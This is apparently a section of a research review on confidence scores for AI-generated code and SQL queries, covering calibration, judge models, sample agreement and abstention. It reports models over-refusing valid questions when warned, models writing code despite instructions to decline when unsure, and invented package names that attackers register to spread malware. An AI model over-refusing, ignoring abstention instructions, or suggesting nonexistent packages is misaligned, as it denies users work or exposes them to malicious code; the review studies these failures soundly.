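This is a hypothesis. There seems to be no published audit of MBPP's Java tests that would confirm or refute it, and most published Java pass rates for MBPP are too old to help. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which introduced the translations, reported results for Codex, CodeGen and InCoder. Codex did best in Python, but all three models are far weaker than those in the 2026 study.

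The labels may be unreliable, though. *MultiPL-E* points out that the prompts in MBPP, unlike those in HumanEval, contain no worked examples. If an exercise asks for the second smallest number in a list and one of its tests uses `[1, 1, 2]`, the expected output could be 1 or 2, depending on whether a repeated number counts twice. If all ten of a model's programs follow the reading the testers did not intend, they will agree, receive a high confidence score and fail, even though a reviewer who saw only the prompt might well accept them.

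LiveCodeBench is less exposed to this. According to Ivanova and colleagues, its problem statements include sample inputs and outputs, its tests come from the original contests, and its makers left out problems with several valid answers. The Java version of MBPP also relies on automatically translated tests. Ivanova and colleagues warn that such translation is sensitive to differences in syntax and runtime behaviour. A one-line check in Python, for example, may need several lines in Java.

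The results for MBPP in Python suggest that vague prompts matter more than faulty translation. Pass rates are low there even without translation, and extra attempts help little. Ren and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1-mini five attempts per problem raised the share solved only from 58% to 65%. In the *Code Is More Than Text* experiment, Qwen3-14B solved nearly every problem when given plans taken from the reference solutions. The tests therefore usually accept a program that follows the intended solution, so broken tests cannot be the main cause of failure in Python. But a plan reveals the algorithm as well as the intended meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the original failures were reasonable readings of an unclear request.

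When a prompt has two possible meanings, a program that follows one can fail tests that enforce the other. If the user wanted the meaning that the tests enforce, the program is wrong and a high confidence score for it is a real failure. If either meaning was acceptable, the label is wrong. SQL labels can also be wrong because they depend on reference queries, which can contain errors.

### Sampling error and newer models

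With only 270 SQL problems, an AUROC can shift noticeably by chance. A standard formula from Hanley and McNeil (1982) gives a 95% margin of about ±0.06 for an AUROC of 0.75 when 45% of the queries are correct. At GPT-4o-mini's base accuracy of 21%, the margin is closer to ±0.08. For functional entropy, the margins are about ±0.05 on Java and ±0.02 to ±0.03 on Python.

The advantage of Python over Java is therefore much too large to be chance. SQL's advantage over Java on functional entropy is less certain. It averages 0.08 and appears with all five models, but the models all answered the same problems, so a lucky or unlucky choice of problems would affect every one of them. The average differences between Java and SQL on token-based scores are 0.03 or less, well within the margin, so there is no good reason to rank one language above the other. Bouchard and colleagues advise more caution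 about comparisons on SQL than on Python or Java.

The HumanEval-X figures are no more precise: with 164 problems per language, each has a margin of error of at least ±0.07. Using the same problems in every language removes some of this error from the comparison, but the changes in order between Python, Java and C++ could still be due to chance.

The newest model in these comparisons is Claude Opus 4.5, which He and colleagues tested only on LiveCodeBench. Stronger models will be harder to evaluate on the same benchmarks because they write fewer wrong programs. If a model solved 98% of the 1,055 Python problems, only about 21 wrong programs would remain, and the margin for an AUROC of 0.85 would grow to about ±0.06, similar to today's margin on SQL.

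### A separate scale for each language

Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, found that a confidence score of 0.9 can mean very different things in different programming languages, which matters to teams that work in several. They used the average token probability of three open models as the confidence score, then compared ordinary rescaling with multicalibration, which fits corrections for groups of programs as well as for the whole set. They grouped programs by language, code length and complexity.

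One of their benchmarks was McEval, from which they took 1,707 tasks in 40 languages. The table shows the average squared gap between confidence and the share of correct programs for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Language | No rescaling | Platt scaling | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| Lua | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Rust | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.036 |

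The original scores for Rust were very inaccurate, with a squared gap of 0.556, or a gap of about 0.75. Platt scaling, which fits one scale to all languages, still left a gap of about 0.5, while multicalibration reduced it to about 0.19. Over the whole benchmark, the Brier skill score for this model rose from 0.16 with Platt scaling to 0.32 with multicalibration. When the researchers used only one kind of group, grouping by language helped most and grouping by complexity helped least.

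Here too, the effects of language and task are mixed together. Ivanova and colleagues note that McEval has different tasks in each language, so the Rust tasks may be harder. This distinction matters less for calibration than for explaining the results, because a scale fitted to a team's own Rust programs corrects for both effects. But adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each language won't make a score better at finding faulty Java programs, because the order of the Java programs stays the same.

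## Deciding when to answer in text-to-SQL systems

When a text-to-SQL tool writes a query with a syntax error, the user gets an error message, so the mistake does little harm. But many wrong queries run normally and return a plausible number or table. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei note in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2026) that the people who rely on these tools often know too little SQL to check the query. A confidence score may then be the only check before someone acts on the result.

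### How a join inflates a total

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in one table and the items of each order in another. Together they contain this:

| Order | Amount | Discounted items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | lamp, rug, chair |
| 2 | $60 | desk |
| 3 | $40 | none |

A manager asks how much money came from orders with at least one discounted item. The answer is $160, but a model may write this query:

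```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
WHERE items.discounted = 1;
```

The join pairs each order with each of its items. Order 1 has three discounted items, so it takes up three rows, each with the full $100. The query adds 100 + 100 + 100 + 60 and returns $360, which is more than the shop earned from all its orders. A correct query uses the items only to choose the orders:

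```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE id IN (SELECT order_id FROM items WHERE discounted = 1);
```

(Writing `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` in the first query also gives $160 here, but it would count two different $60 orders only once.)

Confidence scores can easily miss this fault. The faulty query consists of ordinary tokens, and if the model writes the same join every time, its samples all agree. When run, the faulty and correct queries return different results only if some order has two or more discounted items.

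The same thing happens in real databases. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a question from the BIRD benchmark about how many accounts in North Bohemia had made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting the joined rows gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. BIRD's reference query returns 2,260, so the benchmark marks 55 as wrong.

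### Three reasons to withhold a query

*ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems that talk with the user, starts from the set of all queries that correctly answer a question, given the database and any background knowledge. If the set is empty, the question is unanswerable. If it contains queries with different meanings, the question is ambiguous. Even when the question is clear and answerable, the model may write a query outside the set. Each problem calls for a different response:

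| Problem | Example from the shop | Useful response | Signals that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | "Who complained last month?", with no data on complaints | Explain what is missing | Comparing the question with the tables; token entropy |
| Ambiguous question | "What was our revenue?", when some orders were refunded | Ask, or answer both readings | A separate step that lists the possible readings |
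| Wrong query | The join above | Withhold or review the query | A judge that reads the query; agreement among samples |

Token entropy detects unanswerable questions better than it detects wrong queries. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) scored queries from fine-tuned models by their most uncertain token and filtered out the low-confidence ones. On EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records that includes unanswerable ones, the filter caught 92% of the T5-3B model's errors. It also rejected some correct queries, so the share of questions that received a correct query fell from 71% to 63%. On answerable questions about unfamiliar databases, the filter caught 82% of errors, but the share that received a correct query fell from 71% to 27%.

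*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference on EHRSQL. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.947 for detecting unanswerable questions but only 0.565 for detecting wrong queries from GPT-4o-mini. The first figure is probably too optimistic for real use, because EHRSQL's unanswerable questions come from a few short templates. A simple classifier using only the words of the question reached 0.955 on the same task.

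Asking the model to look for flaws works only partly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, gave 16 models 1,800 flawed questions, along with the valid questions from which they had made them. The flaws included ambiguity as well as missing data. The results depended heavily on the prompt:

| What the prompt told the model | Flawed questions detected | Valid questions that still got a query |
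|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% |

Without a warning, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the most flaws, but only 49% of them. The most strongly worded warning made many models reject valid questions. Qwen3.5-397B wrote queries for only 0.4% of the valid questions, although Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for 94%.

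*PremiseSQL* used prompts, but a system can also use a model's internal signals to decide when to refuse. *LatentRefusal* (2026) applies a probe to these signals to refuse unanswerable questions before any query runs, partly because sampling and comparing several queries takes a lot of computation.

**Ambiguous questions.** With the milder warning, the models in *PremiseSQL* detected 92% of contradictions between a question and the database but only 24% of ambiguities. *Query Carefully* (2025) also found that questions that could refer to more than one column or value were hard to detect.

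Agreement among samples doesn't reliably reveal ambiguity, because a model tends to choose the same reading each time. Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of three requests, in which two requests specify different readings and the third is ambiguous between them. They tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two versions of GPT-6 (Sol and Luna). The prompt asked for alternatives, but models that could answer both specific requests returned both readings of the ambiguous one in only 15% to 58% of cases. In a sample of 55 sets, five queries from the same model for the ambiguous request covered both readings in at most 14 sets.

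Having the model first list the possible readings and then answer each in its own call helped much more. This raised the share of ambiguous questions with every reading answered by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer, and it did not make answers to clear questions less precise.

Ambiguous questions also make SQL labels less reliable, as vague prompts may in MBPP. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, accepting either reading as correct raised the accuracy of the four models from 25% to 57%.

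**Wrong queries.** *SQLens* (2025) combines signals from the database and a language model to find errors in generated queries. The database signals are better at catching structural errors and wrong values, while the model signals are better at catching faulty logic. The studies below mostly concern faulty logic.

### Judges compared with agreement

In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) compared signals on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries per question at temperature 0.7, and each signal scored the most common query. That query returned the same result as the reference query for 45% of questions.

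The judges were language models given the question, BIRD's background hint, the database's tables and columns, and the SQL query. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o gave a yes-or-no verdict, and the probability of "yes" was the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a score from 0 to 100, because Anthropic does not provide token probabilities.

| Signal | AUROC | Difference from text agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
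| Samples with identical text | 0.675 | – |
| Samples with the same structure | 0.619 | – |
| Samples with the same result | 0.613 | – |
| Average token log-probability | 0.669 | −0.006 (−0.028 to +0.017) |
| Similarity of the question to the tables and columns used | 0.553 | – |
| Query runs and returns rows | 0.500 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 | +0.049 (+0.004 to +0.090) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 | +0.095 (+0.053 to +0.138) |
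| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 | +0.101 (+0.060 to +0.141) |

The intervals are paired because Richardson drew 2,000 random resamples of the questions and calculated the difference between two signals on each one. All three judges' intervals exclude zero. They may be somewhat too narrow, though, because questions about the same database are not independent and there were only eight databases.

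Whether a query ran and returned rows did not help predict whether it was correct. Agreement among GPT-4o-mini's samples predicted correctness least well on simple queries, where the model often made the same mistake every time. On those queries, agreement had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.755 for GPT-4o as judge. On queries that need nesting, the samples differed when the model had difficulty, and agreement reached an AUROC of 0.804, close to the judge's 0.819.

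The judge did much better than agreement on questions with arithmetic (0.813 versus 0.716), but slightly worse on the 69 queries that group rows (0.609 versus 0.651). Showing a judge the tables and columns barely changed its AUROC (0.692 without them, 0.688 with them). This suggests that showing them may not help a judge catch errors like the $360 total, which it can detect only by taking into account that one order can have several items.

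The pattern was similar on 490 Spider questions, where text agreement had an AUROC of 0.618 and GPT-4o had 0.712. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.669, but the interval for its advantage over text agreement included zero.

The scores from the two judges, GPT-4o and Claude, had a correlation of only 0.43, so the judges often made different mistakes. Richardson combined their scores with logistic regression, always fitting the weights on one part of the data and scoring another. The combination had an AUROC of 0.822, 0.052 higher than GPT-4o alone (95% interval +0.032 to +0.073).

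The combined score had an expected calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.319 for GPT-4o and 0.210 for Claude. The comparison favours the combined score because its regression used labelled queries to learn how often each score was right, while the single judges' scores were raw. Rescaling GPT-4o's score alone would probably have removed much of its calibration error too.

To measure coverage, Richardson chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half:

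| Target error rate | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No usable threshold | Answers 9%, of which 14% are wrong |
| 30% | No usable threshold | Answers 27%, of which 24% are wrong |
| 40% | No usable threshold | Answers 58%, of which 38% are wrong |

The combined score appears as "all signals" in the results table, so it may include more than the two judges. With the 30% target, a tool given 1,000 questions would answer about 270 and get about 65 of those wrong.

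These error rates are high partly because GPT-4o-mini was wrong more often than right. The best published result on BIRD's test set is now 82%, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). Under the normal curves used earlier, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a threshold that stops 90% of wrong queries, a system with 45% base accuracy would answer 28% of questions, and 19% of those answers would be wrong. With 82% base accuracy, it would answer 43% of questions, and 4% of those answers would be wrong. But a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries instead, the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini as judge fell from 0.724 to 0.677.

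A team can also train its own judge. Richardson's trained judges reached 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but only about 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones, below GPT-4o's average of 0.71. A judge was still needed when GPT-4o-mini revised its own queries, because accuracy rose only from 45% to 47% and the model gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9.

### Token scores that follow SQL syntax

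Entezari Maleki and colleagues reached a different conclusion about token probabilities. Their SQL-aware score ignores tokens that cannot make a query wrong, such as extra spaces and the optional word `AS`, and adds up the probabilities of equivalent choices. If a model gives 0.50 to `!=` and 0.45 to `<>`, which both mean "not equal", the score uses 0.95. The final score is the average or the product of the remaining probabilities.

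On BIRD, the average version had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83 across four models, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for agreement between query results. The product worked better on Spider, whose queries are shorter.

Much of the advantage on BIRD came from running the queries. The main results include what the researchers call execution grounding, which appears to take account of queries that fail to run. Their appendix gives the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 on BIRD with and without it:

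| Score | Without execution | With execution |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of all tokens | 0.630 | 0.749 |
| SQL-aware average | 0.681 | 0.791 |
| Agreement between results | 0.670 | 0.674 |

The SQL-aware rules added 0.04 to 0.05, while execution added about 0.11. Without execution, the SQL-aware score was barely better than agreement. Richardson similarly found that token probability and agreement were nearly tied. Execution would not have helped in Richardson's experiment, because whether a query ran was uninformative there. It may help more with older models that write more broken queries.

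This does not fully explain why the studies differ, since both tested GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, yet agreement between results had an AUROC of 0.763 in one and 0.613 in the other. The studies also used different selections of questions, and Richardson gave the model BIRD's hints, which the other study's published prompts don't include. Either difference could change which errors the model makes.

### Testing a company's confidence score

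In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a score from a product made by the company they founded. The score combines checks on tables, joins, numbers in the written answer and agreement among five samples. The product uses it to decide whether to show the answer, add a warning or withhold it. The company had set the score's rules and thresholds by judgement.

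On BIRD, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers, the score had an AUROC of only 0.624, and the tool withheld 36% of correct answers. Agreement between samples alone had an AUROC of 0.721. The main problem was a step that took the lower of two values, agreement and a checklist value, which fell to zero if the written answer contained any unsupported claim. The tool could therefore withhold a correct number that five samples agreed on because of an unsupported side remark about the data.

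The researchers wrote a new rule based on the share of the five samples, including the one shown, that return the same result as the answer shown. With four or five, the tool shows the answer; with three, it adds a warning; with fewer, it withholds the answer. Other checks can lower the score but not raise it. Before generating any Spider answers, they fixed the rule's code and wrote down four predictions, a practice called pre-registration. The results on 983 Spider questions were:

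| | Original score | New rule | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.566 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| Correct answers withheld | 49.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 54.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy of answers shown without a warning | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% |

The main prediction held, with an AUROC gain of 0.159 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.221). As predicted, the new rule also withheld fewer correct answers without making the answers it showed much less accurate. But GPT-5.1 was already right 92.6% of the time, so the filter had little room to improve accuracy. The new rule also let through more wrong answers. If the original score had withheld the same share of wrong answers as the new rule, it would have withheld about 31% of correct ones.

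The other two predictions failed. An empty result was a strong sign of error on BIRD, but on Spider, 73% of answers with an empty result were correct. The new rule was also predicted to rank answers at least as well as agreement alone, but its AUROC was slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The extra checks, which the new rule keeps, therefore made little difference on Spider. The join check would also miss the $360 error, because it tests whether enough values in the two joined columns match, and every item in the shop has a matching order.

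The test has several weaknesses. Only 73 answers were wrong, fewer than the minimum of 100 the researchers had set. After registering their predictions, they had to rebuild the software and prompts that produced the answers. They also used another language model, GPT-5.4, to determine which answers were correct.

Studies disagree about whether judges do better than agreement and whether combining the two helps. Richardson found that judges did better, and that adding agreement to GPT-4o's score did not help. Venkat and Anjali asked GPT-5.1 how likely its own answers were to be right. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72 on two BIRD runs, no better than agreement, and 0.805 on Spider. Averaging them with agreement did better than either alone, reaching 0.77 on BIRD and 0.84 on Spider.

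The measure of correctness explains part of the difference. Venkat and Anjali used GPT-5.4 to grade answers and accepted those that differed from the reference only in form, while Richardson required matching results. When Venkat and Anjali also required matching results, the AUROC of agreement on Spider fell from 0.749 to 0.651, closer to Richardson's 0.618. But their judge then did worse than agreement on both benchmarks, so the two studies' findings on judges still differ, perhaps because of the models used. Richardson's two best judges were stronger than the model that wrote the queries, while Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 judge its own queries.

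Both studies found that a second provider helps. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once and used its result to break ties in agreement, which raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. The gain was smaller (0.025) with matching results as the measure, but still distinguishable from zero.

### Penalties for wrong answers and an agent's steps

A system that refuses every question gives no wrong answers, so an evaluation must also reward useful answers. *TrustSQL* (2024) introduced a score under which a system earns 1 point for answering correctly or for refusing an unanswerable question. It earns 0 for refusing an answerable question and loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer or any answer to an unanswerable question.

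If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, showing it earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is at least zero when

$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 4 gives 0.8 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The exact threshold is slightly higher if the question may be unanswerable, because refusing could then earn a point. In *TrustSQL*'s tests of commercial models, the best system checked only the question when mistakes carried no penalty. With larger penalties, the best system also checked the query.

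Song and colleagues applied this rule to agents, which can run a query, read the result and try again before answering. Their system, Sentinel, consists of two small classifiers that read the record of the agent's reasoning, queries, results and error messages. One estimates whether the question is answerable and can stop the agent before its first step. The other estimates whether the answer will be correct and can stop an unpromising attempt early or withhold the final answer.

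With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Sentinel lowered the share of EHRSQL questions that GPT-4o answered from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of its answers from 54% to 69%. The average score per question rose from 0.08 to 0.24, while refusing every question would have scored 0.03. Stopping early also saved 13% of the agent's steps without lowering the score. With a penalty of 9, GPT-4o scored −3.02 alone and 0.03 with Sentinel, which withheld nearly every answer because only three had an estimated probability of being correct above 0.9.

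The record of steps helped more with some agents than others. For GPT-4o, the correctness classifier's AUROC rose from 0.705 with the question alone to 0.762 at the end. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 0.742 to 0.898 after one step. These figures all come from one hospital database that the classifiers had seen in training. Richardson's trained judges lost much of their accuracy on new databases, and Sentinel might too.

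Sentinel detected errors best in two weak agents, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Phi-4-mini, with AUROCs of about 0.92. Their answers were right only 22% and 9% of the time, and their records were full of error messages and quick, made-up answers. GPT-4o's failed attempts looked much more like its successful ones. Song and colleagues warn that the signal in agents' records may weaken as agents improve and their failures become less obvious.

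## Programs that are wrong with high confidence

A team that releases code because of its high confidence score makes two assumptions. The first is that a model is uncertain when it writes a wrong program, meaning that something in its internal state differs from when it writes a correct one. The second is that this uncertainty lowers the score, because token probabilities fall or samples disagree. If both assumptions always held, no wrong program would get a high score.

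In practice, each premise holds only some of the time. If a model were unsure about 80% of its wrong programs, and the score reflected that uncertainty in 80% of those cases, 36% of the wrong programs could still get a high score. Rathnasuriya and Yang call such programs overconfident failures.

### Weak signals in four open models

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested how well confidence scores reveal wrong programs from four small open models: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and QwenCoder. They calculated 17 scores from the finished program or from up to ten samples. Six more scores came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each kind of score across the four models:

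| Kind of score | Number of scores | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one program | 7 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| Probabilities across several samples | 5 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Similarity of sampled programs | 3 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Verdict of a language model | 2 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.52–0.63 |
| End of the prompt | 6 | 0.42–0.70 | 0.45–0.62 |

No confidence score had an AUROC above 0.70, and no kind of score was best for every model. The highest AUROCs slightly overstate performance because they were picked from many after the results were known. But HumanEval+ is small, so each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.1, and a true value somewhat above 0.70 is possible.

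Token probabilities were high whether or not the program worked. On HumanEval+, the average token probability was only 0.006 to 0.012 higher for passing programs than for failing ones. The gap was larger for the least probable tenth of the tokens, at 0.035 to 0.060, but programs within each group typically varied by more than that.

Filtering by confidence had mixed results. When the researchers kept the quarter of QwenCoder's MBPP+ programs with the highest average token probability, accuracy rose from 66% to 80%. The same filter lowered OpenCoder's accuracy from 71% to 67%, a difference of about four programs, which could be chance. Recalibration could not fix this, since the highest Brier skill score among the four models after rescaling was 0.041, barely better than always predicting the base accuracy.

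Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, can raise confidence without making it more informative. It increased the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing MBPP+ programs from 0.87 to 0.92, while AUROC stayed close to 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

The researchers then gave each model 50 attempts at every MBPP+ task. CodeLlama never solved about 90 of the 378 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder about 57, and the other two between 45 and 50 each. Models tended to solve a task either reliably or not at all, so more attempts soon stopped helping.

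This result doesn't show that the models were confident about the unsolved tasks, because the study did not compare how the wrong programs behaved. Fifty wrong programs would be easy to flag if they all behaved differently, but not if they all behaved the same. Vague prompts may also have caused some of the failures.

In another experiment, researchers told the models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". They set a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining, but the models tended to write code anyway. One task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder's program checked for a sum of two squares instead, so it would wrongly accept 2 (1 + 1) and wrongly reject 3 (4 − 1). The study gives only this example and doesn't report how often the models declined, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

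**Signs inside the model.** The study's last experiment looked for differences in the hidden activations. At each layer, a program's activations form a matrix with one row per token. The effective rank of this matrix measures how many directions the rows spread over. If the matrix's singular values, divided by their sum, are $q_1, q_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Bigr).$$

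With CodeLlama and QwenCoder on HumanEval+, failing programs had a higher effective rank than passing ones in many middle and later layers. This suggests that a model's internal state can contain signs of an error that its token probabilities do not show. But a longer program can also have a higher effective rank because it has more rows, and the study reports neither a correction for length nor an AUROC. The probes described earlier are better evidence for this, although much of their signal came from task difficulty.

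### Doubtful results on BigCodeBench

In the study, CodeLlama and QwenCoder had higher confidence scores, on average, for programs that failed than for programs that passed. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones. None of the programs in the top quarter of its confidence scores passed.

However, the pass rates behind this result look too low. *OpenCoder* (2024), the technical report on that model, gives pass rates for the same four models or close versions of them:

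| Model | HumanEval+ (study / published) | MBPP+ (study / published) | BigCodeBench (study / published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34% / 40% | 46% / 34% | 6.5% / 22% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70% / 71% | 66% / 66% | 21% / 36% |
| OpenCoder | 78% / 79% | 71% / 69% | 24% / 40% |
| QwenCoder | 71% / 84% | 66% / 72% | 8.2% / 41% |

The two sources agree fairly well on the first two benchmarks, apart from a few gaps of 12 or 13 percentage points. On BigCodeBench, the study's figures are much lower for every model, and the relative shortfall is largest for the two models whose confidence was reversed. QwenCoder's 8.2% is even below the 18% that *OpenCoder* reports for it on just the benchmark's hardest tasks. BigCodeBench also has a version in which the model completes a function from its description, but using that version wouldn't explain the difference, because the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical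 Report* (2024) gives 46% on it even for the base model without instruction tuning.

A fault in the evaluation could explain the low pass rates. For example, the test machine may have lacked some libraries, or the software may have cut off the models' answers. If QwenCoder should have passed 41% of the tasks, about 370 of its 1,046 recorded failures may come from the fault rather than the model.

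Random labelling errors would only pull AUROC towards 0.5. A fault can reverse the ranking only if it affects confident programs more often than others. Answers that repeat the prompt or consist mostly of standard opening lines would have this effect, because such text is easy to predict and does not pass the tests. The study's figures for the least probable tenth of the tokens give slight support to this explanation. For CodeLlama and QwenCoder, those probabilities varied about twice as much among failing programs as among passing ones, while for the other two models the variation was nearly the same in both groups.

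This explanation is unconfirmed, but the reversed confidence on BigCodeBench is still weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment with normal pass rates. The poor results on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ do not depend on the BigCodeBench finding.

### Why other studies report AUROCs above 0.8

Functional entropy and DSDE, which compare how sampled programs behave, both reached AUROCs above 0.8 on LiveCodeBench. None of Rathnasuriya and Yang's scores compares behavior, and their sampling scores use only the programs' text or probabilities.

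Their study and the three-language comparison by Bouchard and colleagues effectively share one score, because perplexity ranks programs in exactly the same order as length-normalised sequence probability. The AUROC of this score averaged 0.60 over the four small models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 0.70 over Bouchard and colleagues' five models on LiveCodeBench. Functional entropy averaged 0.85 on the same LiveCodeBench programs. By this estimate, about 0.10 of the difference between 0.60 and 0.85 comes from the different models and tasks, and 0.15 from the better score.

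The tasks may matter more than the size of the models. In the earlier comparisons, AUROC for the same model was lower on MBPP than on contest problems, and even scores that compare behaviour reached only about 0.7 on MBPP. The best AUROCs for the four small models on MBPP+ were between 0.60 and 0.70, so the studies' results differ much less on short exercises than in their headline figures.

Confidence scores from small models may still flag errors less reliably, but none of these studies varied only model size. Even with a strong model, an AUROC of 0.85 on contest problems may not carry over to short, loosely described functions.

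### Errors that repeat across samples

Comparing behaviour doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. One well-measured example is that models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. A package is reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If someone registers an invented name and uploads malicious code under it, anyone who installs the suggested package will run that code.

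Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, reran 500 prompts that had led models to invent a package, ten times each. The same invented name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. Comparing repeated samples would easily expose the names that never recurred, but for the 43%, every sample would contain the same invented name.

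Token probabilities may not reveal these errors either. When the researchers prevented models from choosing improbable tokens, the rate of invented packages rose slightly. They conclude that a fictitious name is often the most probable choice.

When the researchers asked the models whether particular packages were valid, three of the four were more than 75% accurate at telling real packages from ones they had made up. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. A follow-up question can therefore reveal an error that sampling misses.

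Later work suggests this is hard to exploit in practice. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models on Rust, whose packages are called crates. Having the models check and revise their own answers did not effectively reduce the number of invented crates. The rates were similar across models and hardly changed with sampling settings.

Newer models still name packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on Spracklen and colleagues' prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov took only one sample per prompt, so the study does not show whether newer models repeat the same nonexistent packages as often as older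 ones.

A team can look up each package in the registry without a confidence score, but this check stops working once someone has registered the invented name. Of the 2,282 names that the models invented in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Running the programs would also reveal a missing package, if the comparison treats a crash as a failure. Under Code-MUE's rule for matching errors, ten programs that all stop at the same missing package would appear to agree perfectly.

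### When a second model makes the same mistake

A second model can catch an error that the first one repeats, but only if it doesn't make the same error. Suppose two models judge whether programs are correct. The first wrongly accepts a share $p_1$ of the faulty programs and the second a share $p_2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

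The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If the first model accepts 20% of faulty programs, the results for different second models are:

| Faulty programs the second model accepts | Correlation of errors | Faulty programs both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
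| 20% | 1 | 20% |

In this example, halving the second model's error rate helps more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families. They applied probes to 15 open models that were judging whether statements, not programs, were true. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which also did not cover code, found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

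Comparing two programs' outputs is a better check than comparing two yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong programs can still give different outputs. The comparison misses an error only if the outputs are the same. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how often separately written programs fail together. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, AI coding agents wrote it, using models from several companies and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests then ran on a million random inputs.

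Of these programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

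A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very poor program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original total. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, which makes the improvement less impressive.

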